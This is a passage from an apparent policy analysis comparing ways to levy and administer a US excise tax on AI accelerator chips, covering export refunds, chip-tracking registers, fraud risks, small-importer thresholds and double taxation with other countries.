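Design A needs an extra rule for American packaging plants. If an unregistered foreign designer had chips packaged in Arizona and sold them to a data centre in Texas, there would be no registered designer and no importer to tax. Congress could make the packager liable for chips it released to an unregistered owner, much as it makes terminal operators liable for an unregistered owner's fuel.

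### Design B: importers and packagers pay, with duty suspension

Nobody owes US tax while the accelerators are in Taiwan or Mexico. If the importer in Texas is not registered, it pays the $28,000 with the rest of its customs bill. A registered cloud company can import the server untaxed and pay when it switches the server on. If it sells the unused server to another registered company, the buyer owes the tax instead.

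The Superfund taxes have a similar rule. Companies can exchange stocks of taxable chemicals without paying the tax, but the statute published by CustomsMobile requires both companies to register and the recipient to give the other its registration number.

This arrangement would also spare American packagers a tax larger than their fee. A packager in Arizona could return the finished module to a registered designer, who would pay the tax.

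A registered reseller could sell untaxed chips as tax-paid and then close before paying the tax, as companies did in the fuel trade's daisy chains. To guard against this, the government could require each company to post a bond covering the tax on all the untaxed chips it holds. Data centres could also protect themselves by looking up the serial numbers of chips sold as tax-paid before they pay the reseller.

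A chip could be taxed twice if the importer paid at the border and a registered buyer paid again when switching the server on. To prevent this, the register would have to record the first payment as final, so that nobody could move the chip back into duty suspension.

### Design C: the data centre operator pays

No company before the data centre pays the tax on the accelerators. The Texas operator installs the server, lists the eight serial numbers on its tax return and pays $28,000. The designer, the server maker and the importer each report which chips they supplied and to whom. If the server maker reports supplying eight chips to the Texas operator and the operator lists only six, an auditor asks about the other two.

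The IRS already makes a cruder comparison for the ozone tax. Under an agreement described by The Tax Adviser, customs tells the IRS which potentially taxable products each importer brings in, along with their tariff codes. For chips, customs would also have to pass on serial numbers, because tariff codes do not show how many accelerators a server contains.

Design C would work for companies that make chips for themselves, since it doesn't depend on a sale. But Congress would have to define installation, because an operator might say it was still testing a server that was already doing paid work. The law could make the tax due when paid work began or 90 days after delivery, whichever came first.

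The operator might appear to owe the tax again if it later moved the server to Ohio, but its earlier return would show that it had already paid on those serial numbers.

An operator that never files a return is harder to deal with. Suppliers' reports would identify a buyer that gave its real name, but a shell company could take delivery and disappear. Congress could require sellers to collect the tax in advance from any buyer without a registration number. That would protect the revenue, but some suppliers would again have to remit the tax.

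### Sending the server to Germany

If the server goes to Germany, the amount of American tax depends on when the destination changes.

| Route | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico to Germany, as planned | No tax | No tax | No tax |
| Mexico to Germany, after a Texas customer cancels | Designer pays $28,000 and reclaims it | No tax | No tax |
| Texas warehouse, then Germany | Designer pays $28,000 and reclaims it | No tax if a registered firm holds the server; otherwise the importer pays and reclaims it | No tax |
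| Two years' use in Texas, then Germany | $28,000, with no refund | $28,000, with no refund | $28,000, with no refund |

To reclaim the tax under design A, the designer would need evidence such as a German import declaration listing the eight serial numbers. The IRS would then change the chips' status from paid to exported. If a trader later brought them back to the United States, the importer would owe the tax again.

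If designers paid tax on every accelerator they sold to server factories in Mexico, they would reclaim only about 6% of it, because about 94% of Mexico's server exports go to the United States. This assumes that AI servers follow the same pattern as other servers. Server makers in Taiwan supply more countries, so paying the tax first and reclaiming it later would tie up more money there.

Refusing a refund after two years' use is simple but somewhat harsh on the owner. If accelerators last five years, the government could refund three-fifths of the tax, or $16,800. This would be fairer, but every foreign sale of a used server would then lead to a refund claim. The government has less freedom to refuse a refund for unused chips exported from a Texas warehouse, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

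### Could chip-tracking laws supply the register?

A tax register could be fairly simple. The designer would create an entry for each accelerator when packaging was complete, and companies would then record its sale, import, tax payment, export or destruction. The register would not need to track the chip's daily movements.

Congress may soon authorise a similar record to stop chips being smuggled to China. The Chip Security Act would require location checks or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A House committee approved a version in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The defence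 bill had not become law as of 4 December.

An earlier version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed letting the Commerce Department keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. The department could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing chips sent abroad. Such a record would be good evidence for an export refund.

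But Huizenga's version excludes chips inside the United States. The Commerce Department might have a record of a server in Frankfurt but not of one in Texas, where an American tax authority would most need it. The version also covers only products designed or marketed for data centres, so it would omit gaming cards that a data centre bought in bulk. Congress would have to extend the record or create a separate one for tax.

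Huizenga would accept several kinds of evidence about a chip's location, including audits at the customer's site and regular statements from a trusted company. Another method sends a signal between the chip and a server in a known place, and uses the delay to estimate how far away the chip can be.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. It covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). That is probably no more than Nvidia sells in a week or two. Nvidia said in November that it would make the tool compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, but gave no start date.

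Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Texas from Germany, but not El Paso in Texas from Ciudad Juárez, a Mexican city with server factories just across the border.

Industry accounts conflict on whether chip tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A tax register could start without tracking technology, because it would rely mainly on companies'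 reports and occasional inspections.

A serial number is weak proof if anyone can copy it. A trader could print the number of a taxed accelerator on the label of an untaxed one, and the register would reveal the duplicate only if somebody declared both. Electronic identification would be more secure. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* describes a security module built into the chip that can send a protected signal to a server. An inspector could use such a module to check that the chip matches its label.

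### Fraud, secrecy and small importers

In the early 2000s, gangs in Britain repeatedly imported and exported the same mobile phones and computer chips to claim refunds of value-added tax that nobody had paid. In 2007 Britain made business buyers of these goods, instead of the sellers, account for the tax. Design C also makes the final business buyer pay, and it leaves few refunds to steal.

Design A would be the most exposed to false refund claims. Suppose designers paid tax on 5 million accelerators a year and reclaimed it on 500,000. Refunds would total $1.75 billion, and the government would lose $35 million if 2% of the claims were false. The IRS could reduce the risk by paying refunds only to the company registered as the original taxpayer, and only after the foreign customs authority had confirmed the serial numbers. An honest designer might then wait months for a refund if that authority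 was slow to reply.

The register would also contain commercial secrets. A competitor that could see a cloud company's purchases would learn how fast it was expanding and which chips it preferred. An importer checking a server needs to know only whether each accelerator is listed as tax paid, tax unpaid or exported, so the register could hide the owner and price from importers, though tax officials would need to see more. The Heritage Foundation, which supports the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks based on signal delays can protect users' data, but those checks would not hide the purchase records that a tax register needs.

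Paperwork would be hardest on small importers. A university that brought in one eight-chip server a year might have to learn a reporting system built for companies that import thousands. The ozone tax has an exception for imported products below a minimum level, as CustomsMobile's *Definitions and special rules* shows, and a chip tax could have one too. If 5,000 small importers each brought in eight accelerators a year, exempting them would cost $140 million annually, or 0.8% of the $17.5 billion the tax would raise on 5 million chips.

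Exempting small importers from the tax completely would encourage buyers to split their orders. If the first 16 accelerators a year were free of tax, a company that wanted 1,600 could divide the order among 100 shell companies and avoid $5.6 million in tax. A safer threshold would excuse small importers from registration and regular reports but not from the tax. They could buy servers on which the tax had already been paid, or enter the serial numbers on the customs form and pay at the border. Britain's 2007 reform also had a threshold, with sales below £5,000 staying under the old rules.

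New taxpayers may also need time to learn the system. When the Superfund taxes returned in 2022, the IRS offered relief from penalties for missed tax deposits during the first three quarters.

### When two countries tax the same chip

An American register can prevent the United States from taxing the same accelerator twice, but it can't stop another country from taxing it too. Suppose Taiwan charged $1,000 when a module left the packaging plant, and the United States charged $3,500 when an operator installed it in Texas. The table shows three ways to handle the overlap.

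| Arrangement | Taiwan receives | United States receives | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country makes an allowance | $1,000 | $3,500 | $4,500 |
| United States gives a credit for Taiwan's tax | $1,000 | $2,500 | $3,500 |
| Taiwan refunds its tax on exports | $0 | $3,500 | $3,500 |

The existing American credit for foreign taxes covers income taxes, not excises, so Congress would have to create a new one. The new credit should not exceed the American tax on the chip, since otherwise the United States would be refunding money that another government had collected. With that limit, the total tax equals the higher of the two countries' taxes.

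A credit removes the double charge, but it gives the upstream country a reason to raise its tax. If Taiwan increased its charge to $3,500, the total tax would stay the same and Taiwan would receive all of it. Designers and data centres would have little reason to object, because only the American treasury would lose money. Congress could discourage this by limiting the credit to, say, $1,000, but chips would then be partly taxed twice if Taiwan charged more.

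Anyone claiming the credit would also have to prove that the foreign tax was paid and never refunded, as the fuel rules require for the first tax. If Taiwan secretly refunded its $1,000 after the United States had given the credit, the chip would bear only $2,500 in tax. The two tax authorities would have to exchange records by serial number, and the United States would have to cancel the credit if Taiwan later refunded its tax.

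Germany would face the same choice with chips already taxed in the United States. Suppose Germany charged $2,000 on installation, and the United States had already charged an American designer $3,500 and did not refund the tax on export. If Germany credited the US tax in full, it would collect nothing on a chip used in Frankfurt. Germany would prefer the United States to refund its tax, just as the United States would prefer Taiwan to refund its tax.

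Governments could avoid credits by agreeing that only the country where a company first installs a chip may tax it. The EU's excise system similarly gives the duty to the country where goods leave duty suspension. Countries with many data centres would gain from this, but Taiwan would give up its chance to tax exports. If Taiwan refused and Congress offered no credit, an accelerator packaged in Taiwan would be taxed $1,000 more than one packaged in Arizona. The US government might accept that difference if it wanted more packaging plants at home.
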